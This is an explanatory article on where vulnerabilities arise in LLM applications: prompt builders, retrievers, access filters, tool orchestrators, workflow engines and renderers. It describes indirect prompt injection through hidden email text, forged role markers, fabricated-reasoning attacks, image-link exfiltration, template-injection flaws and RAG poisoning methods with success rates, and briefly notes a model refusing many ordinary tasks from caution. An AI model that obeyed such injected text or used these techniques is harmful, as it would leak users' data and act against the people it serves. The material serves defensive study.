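# Where vulnerabilities sit in LLM applications: prompt builder, retriever and index, access-control filters, tool orchestrator, workflow engine and renderer

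## How an LLM application is built and where it must decide what to trust

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It cannot look up a document, send an email or draw a web page by itself. An LLM application combines the model with other software that does these jobs, sends the model text and uses its output. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines such a system as a set of software components that includes user interfaces, databases, code for processing input and output, and the model itself. These systems therefore have the security flaws of ordinary software, plus new ones that come from the model and from the way developers connect it to the other components.

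Six parts of that software, or zones, handle most of the processing outside the model: the prompt builder, the retriever and index, the access-control filter, the tool orchestrator, the workflow engine and the renderer. In each zone, the developer must decide how far the code may trust the data it receives, and often does so without noticing.

A mid-sized company might run an assistant for its staff that answers questions from the company's documents and email and can open support tickets. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and the user's own attachments as material for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Somebody other than the user may have written the text in any of these sources.

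### One question through the six zones

Maria, who works in sales, asks the assistant whether the network supplier has fixed the fault at the Leeds office, and asks it to open a ticket if not.

Maria's question first reaches the workflow engine, the code that sets the order of the steps and stores their state. The engine receives the question with her login identity and starts the first step, a search. Maria wrote the question, but the engine also loads the earlier conversation, which may contain answers the model generated last week from someone else's documents.

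The retriever and index handle the search. Before Maria typed her question, this code split the company's documents and email into passages and stored each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. Now it compares the embedding of her question with the stored ones and passes on the nearest few, such as a page of the IT team's handbook, an old ticket and two emails from the supplier. Colleagues with editing rights wrote the handbook page, but anyone who knows an email address at the company can put text into the index by sending a message to it.

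The access-control filter receives Maria's identity and the candidate passages, and it removes any she isn't allowed to open, such as the network team's private notes. In some designs, it runs before the search and limits what the retriever can find. The filter relies on permission records written by administrators and by document owners, who add to them whenever they share a document. The retriever checks relevance and the filter checks permission, but neither checks who wrote a passage. The supplier's emails pass the filter because they are in Maria's inbox.

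Next the prompt builder joins everything into the model's input: the developer's rules, Maria's question, the surviving passages, the conversation so far and a description of the ticket tool. It has to measure length in tokens, the units into which software splits text for a model; "ticket" may be one token and an unusual surname three. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can read at once. The company's mail archive is many times too large for it, which is why the assistant needs a retriever. The prompt builder's output is a single run of text with at least four authors: the developer, Maria, the IT team and the supplier.

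The model then produces text, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool. According to NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, such a request is typically a small structured object holding the name of a function and its arguments. The tool orchestrator receives that object, turns it into one call to the ticket system and returns the result. Although the model wrote the arguments, anyone whose text was in the context window may have shaped them. The result can also introduce text from new authors, because it can quote tickets that other people filed. NCC Group, a security consultancy that attacks AI applications for its clients, regards these function calls as the prime target in the whole application.

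Control now returns to the workflow engine. It calls the model again if the job needs it, waits for Maria's approval if the company requires that for new tickets, and retries if the ticket system times out. Because the engine manages the sequence of steps and the orchestrator only handles individual calls, flaws such as an approval that remains valid after the request has changed are flaws in the engine.

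The renderer comes last and turns the model's final text into what Maria's browser displays. That text is usually in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. Again, anyone whose words the model read could be an author of the text.

### Trust boundaries and what crosses them

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a part that acts on it. The assistant has one where the supplier's email enters the prompt and another where the model's request reaches the ticket system. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* (GTKlondike, 2023), an early attempt to map these points, identifies three: between the model and the outside world, between the model and the functions it can call, and between the model and private data. On that map, attacks can cross the boundary with the outside world in both directions, because a user can send in hostile text and the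 model's output can carry an attack back out to a user.

The danger in a crossing usually comes from a sink on the far side, an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input. If the orchestrator let the model write its own database queries to look up old tickets, the line of code that runs those queries would be a sink, but a line that only counts the words in the model's answer would not be.

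Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it, as when an employee tries to get the assistant to ignore its rules and print its hidden instructions. It is indirect when it arrives through a document, web page, email or tool result. For example, the supplier's email might contain instructions to the assistant in white text on a white background, which Maria can't see. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, instead defines prompt injection as the developer's mistake that lets such an attack work. Developers make this mistake when they join their instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. This definition is more useful for repairing an application, since a company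 can change its own code but not what strangers put in their emails.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority. The supplier has no right to search Maria's mail, but the assistant does because Maria does, and a hidden line in the supplier's email might trick it into searching. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this the most dangerous pattern in applications whose models can act. They say that to prevent it, the system must track who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it. The six-zone walk above shows how easily an application loses that information. The filter has a record of whose permission applies, and the retriever may have a record of where a passage came from, but the prompt builder reduces both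 to plain text.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place an attacker can read. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe a route that needs no tool. The attacker gets the model to include in its answer an image whose web address contains private data. When the browser fetches the image, the data goes to the attacker's server. Maria would see an answer about Leeds and perhaps a broken picture, while the server's log would hold the price from a rival supplier's quotation.

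Two public catalogues record flaws of this sort. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers individual vulnerabilities, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers types of weakness. Suppose the assistant's retriever comes from an open-source library, and a researcher finds that it sometimes returns other users' passages. The flaw gets a CVE entry, which points to a CWE type such as missing authorisation. The entry also carries a severity score, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A leak that any logged-in employee could trigger would score higher than one that needed an administrator's password. If the company had written the retriever itself, the flaw would normally get no CVE entry, because the catalogue mostly covers software that other people also run.

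### Why the model is not a zone

The list of zones leaves out the LLM because an application's developers cannot repair the model the way they would repair code. They have to build everything around it on the assumption that it may produce what an attacker wants. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) does include the model, as an asset to protect, a control and a threat actor at the same time.

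David C explains the difficulty by comparison with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A database engine handles commands and data differently. A developer can therefore use a parameterised query, which sends the user's text separately from the command, so the engine never treats that text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the developer's rules and the supplier's email are both just tokens. Developers can mark the email as data, and model makers can train models to respect the mark, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make.

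From this NCC Group derives a rule for how far to trust what comes out. The output of a model deserves the trust due to the author of the least trusted text it has read. Written as a formula, if t(s) is the trust that the developer would give to the author of source s, then the output deserves

t(output) = min t(s), taken over every source s in the context window.

Maria's assistant has read the developer's rules, Maria's question, the IT handbook and the supplier's emails. Its output is therefore only as trusted as the supplier's emails, because an output takes the lowest trust level among its inputs. The developer's instructions can't raise that level. The low level also carries over to later outputs. If the assistant summarises the supplier's email and the workflow engine saves the summary in the conversation history, tomorrow's answer starts from the same low level, even if the question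 has nothing to do with Leeds.

David C relays a similar rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these attacks, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Applied strictly, this prevents the assistant from doing half of what Maria asked. The supplier isn't allowed to open tickets in the company's system, so an assistant that has just read the supplier's email can't open one either. Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* describes a way to open the ticket while keeping the rule. One instance of the model reads the email and has no tools. Ordinary code takes a single value from it, such as yes or no to whether the fault persists, and passes that value to another instance that can open tickets but never sees the email. A lying supplier can then do little more than cause a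 wrong yes or no.

Models now resist prompt injection far better than they did, which raises the question of whether the rule is still necessary. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic tested its Opus 5 model in July 2026. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

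These figures indicate a lower risk but don't guarantee safety. Zero successes in 129 independent trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent (roughly 3 divided by 129). That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. An attacker also gets more than 15 tries at a company that receives thousands of outside emails a day. Brauchler writes that no secure mechanism exists to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output. This is true if "secure" means reliable against a determined opponent, but it overstates the everyday risk of a current model reading an ordinary inbox. A developer might reasonably use the better odds to decide how often to interrupt Maria for approval, but not to decide which tools the model can use without her approval.

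### What location adds to the name of an attack

Security writing on LLMs mostly groups problems by attack name, as the OWASP list of top risks largely does. These names help people recognise an incident but are less useful for deciding what to change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that developers also need to know where in a system the problem arises, which trust boundary failed, what authority the model had and how the defences work together.

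Their example is "poisoning", which covers corrupted training data, search-index documents, tool descriptions, memory and monitoring logs. If a handbook page at Maria's company is poisoned, someone must delete it, rebuild that part of the index and find out who could edit the page. If a tool description is poisoned, the company must remove the tool or lock its description to a reviewed version. If the model's training data is poisoned, the company can't repair it and must wait for the model's maker or switch models. "Prompt injection" is also too broad a label, since the text can come directly from the user, from a retrieved document, from stored memory or from a tool's output.

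Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore sort vulnerabilities into eight stages, from gathering training data to maintaining the finished system. The right-hand column below lists their stages beside the zones of the assistant.

| Stage | Some weaknesses at that stage | Where it falls in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | private data or malicious documents in the training text | outside the zones |
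| Pretraining | memorised rare strings, hidden triggers | outside the zones |
| Post-training alignment | corrupted examples of good behaviour | outside the zones |
| Packaging and supply chain | tampered model files, vulnerable libraries | mostly outside, though a bad library can sit in any zone |
| Retrieval and memory | planted documents, memory that mixes users | retriever and index, access-control filter, workflow engine |
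| Prompting and inference | direct injection, leaked instructions | prompt builder |
| Tool and agent execution | excessive privileges, corrupted stored state | tool orchestrator, workflow engine |
| Deployment and maintenance | exposed servers, secrets in logs, no way to undo an update | mostly outside |

The eight stages match the six zones only roughly. Half of the stages are over before the company's developers write any code, and the renderer is missing from the table because the scheme has no separate stage for display. Díaz and colleagues do include one when they go through an agent's parts. The eight stages suit someone who has to account for a model's whole life, but the six zones are more useful for finding which file to change in the application's source code.

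Privacy shows why the difference matters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that training a model to memorise less will not help if the retriever returns documents the user should not see. A perfect access-control filter also will not protect a password that a developer pasted into the prompt builder's fixed instructions. All of these problems would appear as "data leakage" in a list of attack names, but they need different repairs, often by different teams.

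The harm a flaw can do also depends on the authority of the deployment it sits in. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment as the model, the code that builds its context, the data it can reach, its tools, the authority it holds and the human oversight over it. Two companies can run the same model with the same flawed library and face very different losses if one assistant can only answer questions and the other can also open tickets. A severity score in a public catalogue describes the flaw in general, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose a risk score for the deployment itself, R = f(E, F, I, D, O), based on exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, maturity of the defences and observability, which is the ability to reconstruct an incident afterwards. They don't specify f, so the formula is a sensible checklist but can't be used to calculate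 a score.

### Where the six zones blur

When it is hard to say where a flaw sits, a workable rule is to assign it to the zone whose code has to change to fix it. Sometimes more than one zone qualifies. For example, a hidden line in the supplier's email might pass through the retriever, the prompt builder and the renderer before any data leaks, and a change to any of them might have stopped it. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used a chain like this.

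Real products also merge the zones. Microsoft describes Copilot's work in four steps: the user enters a prompt, Copilot adds relevant data to it, the model responds, and Copilot processes the response before returning it. In that last step, Copilot retrieves more data, runs safety checks and security and privacy reviews, and generates commands for the app. The step therefore combines the retriever, filter and orchestrator described above. Microsoft also states that Copilot reaches only data the signed-in user has permission to see, which requires every further retrieval to respect those permissions. Zenity Labs, a security research group, notes that Copilot can query its data sources several times within this seemingly linear sequence, depending on the prompt and earlier results. In such a product, the zones are better understood as jobs than as separate programs. An outside researcher who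 sees only the prompt and the answer may be unable to tell which job failed.

Some risks fall outside the six zones. GTKlondike left training-data poisoning out of the 2023 map because an application developer starts from a finished model, and asked for a real case from outside academic work before adding it. That is a reasonable limit on scope, but it is no guide to the size of the risk. Model files are also outside the zones, though a file from a public hub can include code that runs as soon as a server loads it. The servers that run models and their supporting software have flaws too. Moia and colleagues recall that ChatGPT once leaked the names, email addresses and payment addresses of active users through a fault in an open-source dependency. The leak required no injected instruction, and a company could secure all six zones and still have the same one.

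## The prompt builder: joining trusted and untrusted text

The prompt builder may be only a few dozen lines of code. Most of its failures happen because the joined text no longer carries a record of where each part came from.

### How the builder assembles a prompt

The builder starts from a template, a fixed text with named slots. The template for Maria's assistant might contain the company's rules in full, then slots for the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, the results of tool calls and the new question. A template engine, the same kind of library web developers use to make pages, copies the current values into the slots.

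The builder does this more than once per question because the model keeps nothing between calls. When the ticket system replies, the builder assembles the whole prompt again with the reply added. A supplier's email added at the first step is therefore usually still in the prompt when the model selects an action at the fifth.

A second template, the chat template supplied by the model's maker, then wraps each message in markers that show its role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. Most models are built to take a conversation in which every message has a role. Developers who use a hosted model send a list of messages with roles, and the provider's servers add the markers.

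Makers train their models to give these roles different authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, summarised the intended ranking from several vendors' documents. Applied to Maria's assistant, it looks like this:

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it | Authority it should have |
|---|---|---|
| The company's rules | the developers | high |
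| Description of the ticket tool | the developers | high |
| Maria's question and earlier messages | Maria | medium |
| The assistant's earlier answers | the model | low or none, depending on the vendor |
| Handbook page, old ticket, supplier's emails | colleagues and outsiders | none |
| Reply from the ticket system | whoever filed the tickets | none |

The ranking also gives no authority to text that a user quotes. But if Maria pastes the supplier's email into her question, the builder puts both in one user message, and no role marker shows where her own words stop.

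### Cutting to length

A prompt has to fit the context window, or a lower limit that the company sets to save money. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens. The rules take 600, the retriever has supplied five passages of 1,500 each, and the question takes 100:

600 + 5 × 1,500 + 100 = 8,200

The builder must drop 200 tokens. A builder designed for chat may drop the oldest text, because the start of a long chat is usually the least useful part. Here the oldest text is the start of the rules. The model receives only the last 400 of the developers' 600 tokens of rules, starting mid-sentence, and no error message appears.

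An outsider can cause this on purpose. If the supplier's email is 1,900 tokens long and the code doesn't cap its length, the total reaches 8,600 and the cut removes all 600 tokens of rules.

To fix this, the builder first reserves 700 tokens for the rules and the question, which leaves 7,300. Only four whole passages fit, so it drops the least relevant one and has 1,300 tokens left for the answer, which often counts towards the same limit. It should also cut text before it adds any markers. Cutting the finished prompt can remove the marker that closes a passage, which makes Maria's question look like part of the supplier's email.

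Even complete rules can become less effective if they are long. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to measure how strongly the model registers each token as system text. This measure fell steadily with distance from the start of the prompt, and adding system markers later in the prompt made no difference. This is a good reason to keep rules short and put the important ones first.

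### When the template engine runs the user's text

Filling a slot is safe as long as the engine treats the value as plain text. But template engines also evaluate any expression in the template itself, and these expressions can do arithmetic, loop over lists and look up the properties of objects. If a developer joins outside text into the template before rendering it, the engine evaluates expressions in that text as if the developer had written them. If someone types a multiplication in the engine's notation, the finished prompt contains the product. In Jinja, a common template engine for Python, an expression can often start from a harmless object and reach functions that run operating-system commands. The attacker's code then runs on the server before the application calls the model.

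The package spacy-llm, which connects LLMs to a popular text-processing library, had a flaw of this type until version 0.7.3 fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25362* (2025) gives the flaw, which GitHub lists as GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h, a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It classifies the flaw under both template engines (CWE-1336) and general code injection (CWE-94). The score assumes an attacker who can reach the software over a network without logging in. However, the attack enters through the template field, where chat messages don't normally end up. A company whose developers write every template would be much less exposed than one that lets customers design their own prompts.

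PySpur, a tool for building LLM workflows, came closer to being exploitable through a user's message alone. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-6518* (2025), versions up to 0.1.18 passed the argument that carries the user's message to Jinja as template text.

Templates can also come from unexpected places, such as a downloaded model file. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* describes how llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on one's own computer, rendered the chat template from that file without a sandbox. Whoever made the file could run code on the computer of anyone who used it. In November 2025 CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed a related flaw in LangChain, a widely used framework for LLM applications, where template syntax gave access to Python's internal objects. Both projects have since released fixes.

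The spacy-llm flaw is ordinary code injection, and it would be just as dangerous in a program without a language model. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to illustrate model-mediated exposure, in which an attack works through the model, and traces a path through prompt templates and model-generated content. Such a path may exist in some applications, but an attacker can exploit the flaw without it.

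It can also be fixed completely, unlike the failures that involve the model. To fix it, developers keep the template constant, pass outside text only as values, and run the engine in a sandbox that blocks access to object internals.

### One sequence with no enforced labels

A builder without that bug still discards information. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data segments, such as documents and tool results. The model should follow instructions in s and u but use d only as information. The application holds these in memory as separate objects, but only role markers distinguish them in the finished prompt.

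Ye and colleagues tested how much models rely on those markers. They trained their probes on identical web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still rated this text as 76 to 88 percent user and at most 20 percent tool, so the models were relying mostly on how the text sounded.

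To see whether this affects attacks, the researchers hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages 1,000 times and varied only the wording around it. The model obeyed 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. A plain statement that the following text came from the user often made the command register more strongly as user text.

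Attackers can also imitate the model's private reasoning. In a web-page task, most of the tested models ignored an ordinary hidden command at least 98 percent of the time. When Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning that justified the command, it succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts. In a similar attack through chat, they rewrote the fabricated reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This is strong evidence that the attack's success depended mainly on style. The probe measurements come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may track roles differently.

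### Forged role markers

An attacker can copy the markers as well as the tone. The supplier's email might contain imitations of the marker that ends a tool result and the marker that opens a user's turn, followed by a request written the way Maria writes.

In modern models, each real marker is a special token, a single unit reserved for the chat template. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an email spells out a marker, the software breaks the text into several ordinary tokens. The forged marker therefore differs from the real one in the token sequence. A developer who runs an open-weight model and joins everything into one string before converting it to tokens can lose this protection, because the conversion may turn the attacker's copy into the real special token.

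Even where the protection works, models often fail to use it. Edelman and colleagues put forged user turns into tool results and compared how often models carried out the forged requests and the real user's requests. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 percent of tasks when the real user requested them and 47.8 percent when the request was forged. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6 and 29.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two better, at 34.8 and 22.0 percent. In a simpler test with errands such as forwarding an email, forged requests succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5 percent of the time.

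This seems to conflict with Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. But Edelman and colleagues let the characters in the attacker's text reach the model unaltered, while a real tool may filter them, and they counted attacks as successful even when the model only carried out a harmless task. In AgentDojo, Opus 5 didn't complete about seven in ten of the tasks, no matter who asked. Much of its resistance there seems to come from caution about the request itself, which would do little to protect Maria if the supplier asked for something she might plausibly want.

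Forged role markers can also make a longer deception more effective. *ChatInject* (2025), by Hwan Chang, Yonghyun Jun and Hwanhee Lee, tested fake conversations that lead up to the attacker's request. These succeeded 13.8 percent of the time on average as plain text and 45.6 percent with forged markers. Models whose real templates use short, explicit role markers tended to be more vulnerable than Grok-2, whose template barely marks roles.

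The builder can remove forged markers before it joins the text, but relying on the template engine for this gives only partial protection. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, the default prompt-template format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit. Handlebars escapes characters that are dangerous in a web page when a slot uses double braces, but inserts the text unchanged when it uses triple braces. Escaping breaks markers made of angle brackets, but not those made of square brackets, a speaker's name and a colon, or a Markdown heading.

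Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models. With GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of one angle-bracket style from 56 to 12 percent, but the colon style succeeded every time with or without escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack in both conditions. Each trial put the whole prompt into a single user message, so the figures don't apply directly to builders that send separate messages with roles. The results still show that a filter has to be written specifically for prompts. It should also cover other model families' markers, since Edelman and colleagues tried several styles on each model and picked the best one.

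### Why a prompt cannot work like a parameterised query

David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre describes how the industry dealt with SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, developers adopted safer defaults after a decade of leaks, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Prompt injection could become rare in the same way if somebody found an equivalent of the parameterised query. The argument that no prompt builder can provide one has five premises.

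1. A parameterised query protects a database because it fixes the structure of the command before the user's text arrives.
2. This is possible because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates orders from information. "Forward this to accounts" is an order in Maria's question and merely information in an email she wants summarised.
3. A model converts each token into numbers with one shared table, whoever wrote the token. Any label that the builder adds is therefore more input of the same kind.
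4. The untrusted text has to influence the output. A model that ignored the supplier's email could not summarise it.
5. The model's respect for labels comes from training on a finite number of examples, and attackers can write text unlike any of them.

It follows that a builder can label text but cannot guarantee that the model will act on the labels.

The first two premises come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which concludes that separation must be enforced outside the model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) develop the other three in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* and try to derive a theorem from them. They found that 61.5 to 82.3 percent of the distinct tokens in published system prompts also occur in users' messages, depending on the model family. The fifth premise is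 persuasive because so many texts are possible. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of only 50 tokens.

At the centre of the theorem is a limit on how well anything can recover the source of a text from the model's internal numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ in those numbers. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5 percent of the time.

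The theorem proves less than it appears to because Pant and colleagues assume part of the overlap between trusted and untrusted text. Single tokens clearly overlap, since "the" is represented by the same numbers in a rule and in an email. Later layers of the model also take in the surrounding tokens, and the overlap there is an assumption, supported by measurements from one model with 8 billion parameters. Edelman and colleagues describe how a model could still tell the two kinds of text apart. Outside text cannot contain a special token, so the model only has to look back to the latest one and read the role beside it, which a two-layer network can do. Models don't reliably learn this method because, in ordinary training conversations, relying on style or on anything that resembles a marker works almost as well.

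The definition from Pant and colleagues also has a problem. It requires a model's decisions to stay the same when someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning, but a model that obeyed every injected instruction, however it was encoded, would meet that requirement.

Neither objection refutes the fifth premise, which is enough to rule out a parameterised prompt. A database keeps commands and data separate even for inputs that nobody foresaw, but a model does so only as far as its training generalises.

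Labels that attackers cannot forge would reduce successful attacks but not eliminate them. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed several models so that the same token is represented by different numbers in data and in instructions. The application decides which text counts as data, and nothing written in an email can change that. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. The models were small and had no training against attacks, so there may be room for improvement. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list typed regions of the context window and non-executable blocks of data among the open research directions, and see the difficulty as making such labels affect what the model does.

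David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking whose authority lies behind a request, but they can only make a model's confusion less likely and less damaging. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

### How much marking and training help

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text. In spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, the builder puts delimiters around outside text or encodes it so that it looks different from instructions. David C notes that simple XML tags can also help. How well marking works on its own depends on the model. In the ASIDE experiments, the comparison models had reserved markers around the data and a prompt explaining them, but attacks still succeeded 45.6 percent of the time on the harder benchmark.

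Other methods train the model to follow the delimiters. The input has an instruction part and a data part with delimiters between them, and the attacker can write only in the data part. The usual goal, as stated in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), is for the model to ignore any instruction in the data part and remain as useful as before. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known versions. StruQ, short for structured queries, fine-tunes a model to recognise the two parts. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several ranks, with system text above user text and user text above tool output.

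Such training works well against the attacks it covers. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against text that imitates a user's style, and it then resisted new examples of that attack. The model improved only slightly against forged markers, reaching at most 36.2 percent accuracy, and did not improve against forgeries in its own native format. Training against forged markers gave no protection against imitated style. In a miniature model built for the purpose, training against style attacks made forged markers more effective, because the model switched from relying on style to relying on markers.

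This helps to explain why models that score well on published benchmarks can still fail against real attacks. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark results. They conclude that models memorise known attacks but still don't identify who is speaking. This may overstate the problem, since the newest models also refuse many attacks they can't have seen.

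Detectors check the text before the model acts on it. PIShield uses a model's internal numbers at the last token of a document to classify whether the document contains an instruction. It wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of clean texts and missed 1.4 percent of attacks on average. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 40.3 percent of the clean texts in the same tests. When attacks are rare, even PIShield's lower rate would make most alarms false. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at about 12,000, or one in 100,000. At that rate, PIShield would raise about 500 false alarms for each real attack. The ratio would be better for a busy inbox targeted by attackers, but someone would still have to deal with the alarms.

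Edelman and colleagues detect forged messages using the true source of every message, which the prompt builder already has. Their probes estimate which role the model assigns to the text it is reading, and raise an alarm if part of a tool result registers as another role. The method separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly and outperformed probes trained on actual attacks. It cannot catch an injection that isn't disguised as text from another source. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model can use it only if the provider offers it.

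### Reading the prompt back

None of these defences makes it safe to put secrets in the prompt. Anything in the context window can reappear in an answer, and users regularly get models to repeat their instructions. OWASP (2026), the security non-profit behind the best-known list of LLM risks, published a new edition of that list in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists hidden context exposure among the new edition's categories. The previous edition had a narrower category for leaks of the system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security training company, explains that the new category also covers retrieved text, tool descriptions and anything else the application adds without showing the user.

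The damage from a leak depends on what the developers put in the prompt. If the rules of Maria's assistant contain only instructions about tone, a leak is embarrassing at most. If they contain a password for the ticket system, anyone who extracts them can log in without the assistant. A rule that only directors may see salary figures is a different problem, because it relies on the model to enforce a permission that the access-control filter should enforce. Tool descriptions are harder to keep out, since the model needs them to write a request. They also reveal tool names and parameters that an attacker can target, so the builder should include only the tools that the current task requires.

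Developers can find most of these problems by imagining that the whole prompt is public. Any password they would then have to change belongs in the tool orchestrator's settings, where ordinary code can add it to the request after the model has written the arguments.

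## The retriever and index: choosing what the model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), even a flawless prompt builder passes on whatever text the retriever selects. The retriever may select five passages out of a million, and the model answers without seeing the rest. An attacker who can get text into the index therefore doesn't have to break any software, because the text only has to rank high enough to be selected. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, attributes RAG's weakness to systems trusting retrieved evidence by default.

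### From document to ranked list

In the first stage, called ingestion, code fetches each page, email or ticket and converts it to plain text. The conversion usually discards colours and font sizes, so white text on a white background becomes as readable as any other text.

The code then splits the text into passages. For one experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Splitting can separate a statement from its context. If a handbook page opens with a warning that it is out of date, only the first passage contains that warning, and the retriever may select a later passage without it.

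Next, an embedding model computes each passage's embedding, also called its vector. Some retrievers use a separate model for questions. To compare Maria's question with a passage, the retriever measures how closely their two vectors point in the same direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The upper part is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction affects the result. Some retrievers skip the division, which favours longer vectors.

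Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Maria's question about Leeds has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's notice about the fault | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Handbook page on network faults | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| Planted passage | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.00 |

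All these vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection. With k = 2, the model would normally read the notice and the handbook page. Once the planted passage is in the index, it replaces the handbook page, which still scores 0.80 but is no longer in the top two.

Plain top-k selection returns k passages even if nothing in the index answers the question, so an attacker's passage has the least competition on subjects that nobody else has written about, such as a fault that happened last night. A developer can set a minimum score, but a passage that copies the question will score above it.

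Comparing a question with every stored vector takes time, so many large indexes search only the most promising regions and miss a few good passages. Many applications then add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together. In the tests reported in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the retriever supplied 100 candidates and the re-ranker kept five.

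### The two conditions for a planted passage

Zou and colleagues ran the first systematic attack of this kind and identified two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It must rank among the top k for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

To work, a planted passage has to be retrieved and then control the model's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted passages that just repeated the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3 percent of the time. Text optimised purely to control the model succeeded 2 percent of the time, because the retriever never picked it.

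The PoisonedRAG attack joins two pieces of text. An LLM writes the first, a false passage of about 30 words that supports the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker checks that this passage convinces a model when it is the only passage in the prompt, which took about two attempts on average. The second piece is meant to get the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can tune the wording further, but this made little difference to the results.

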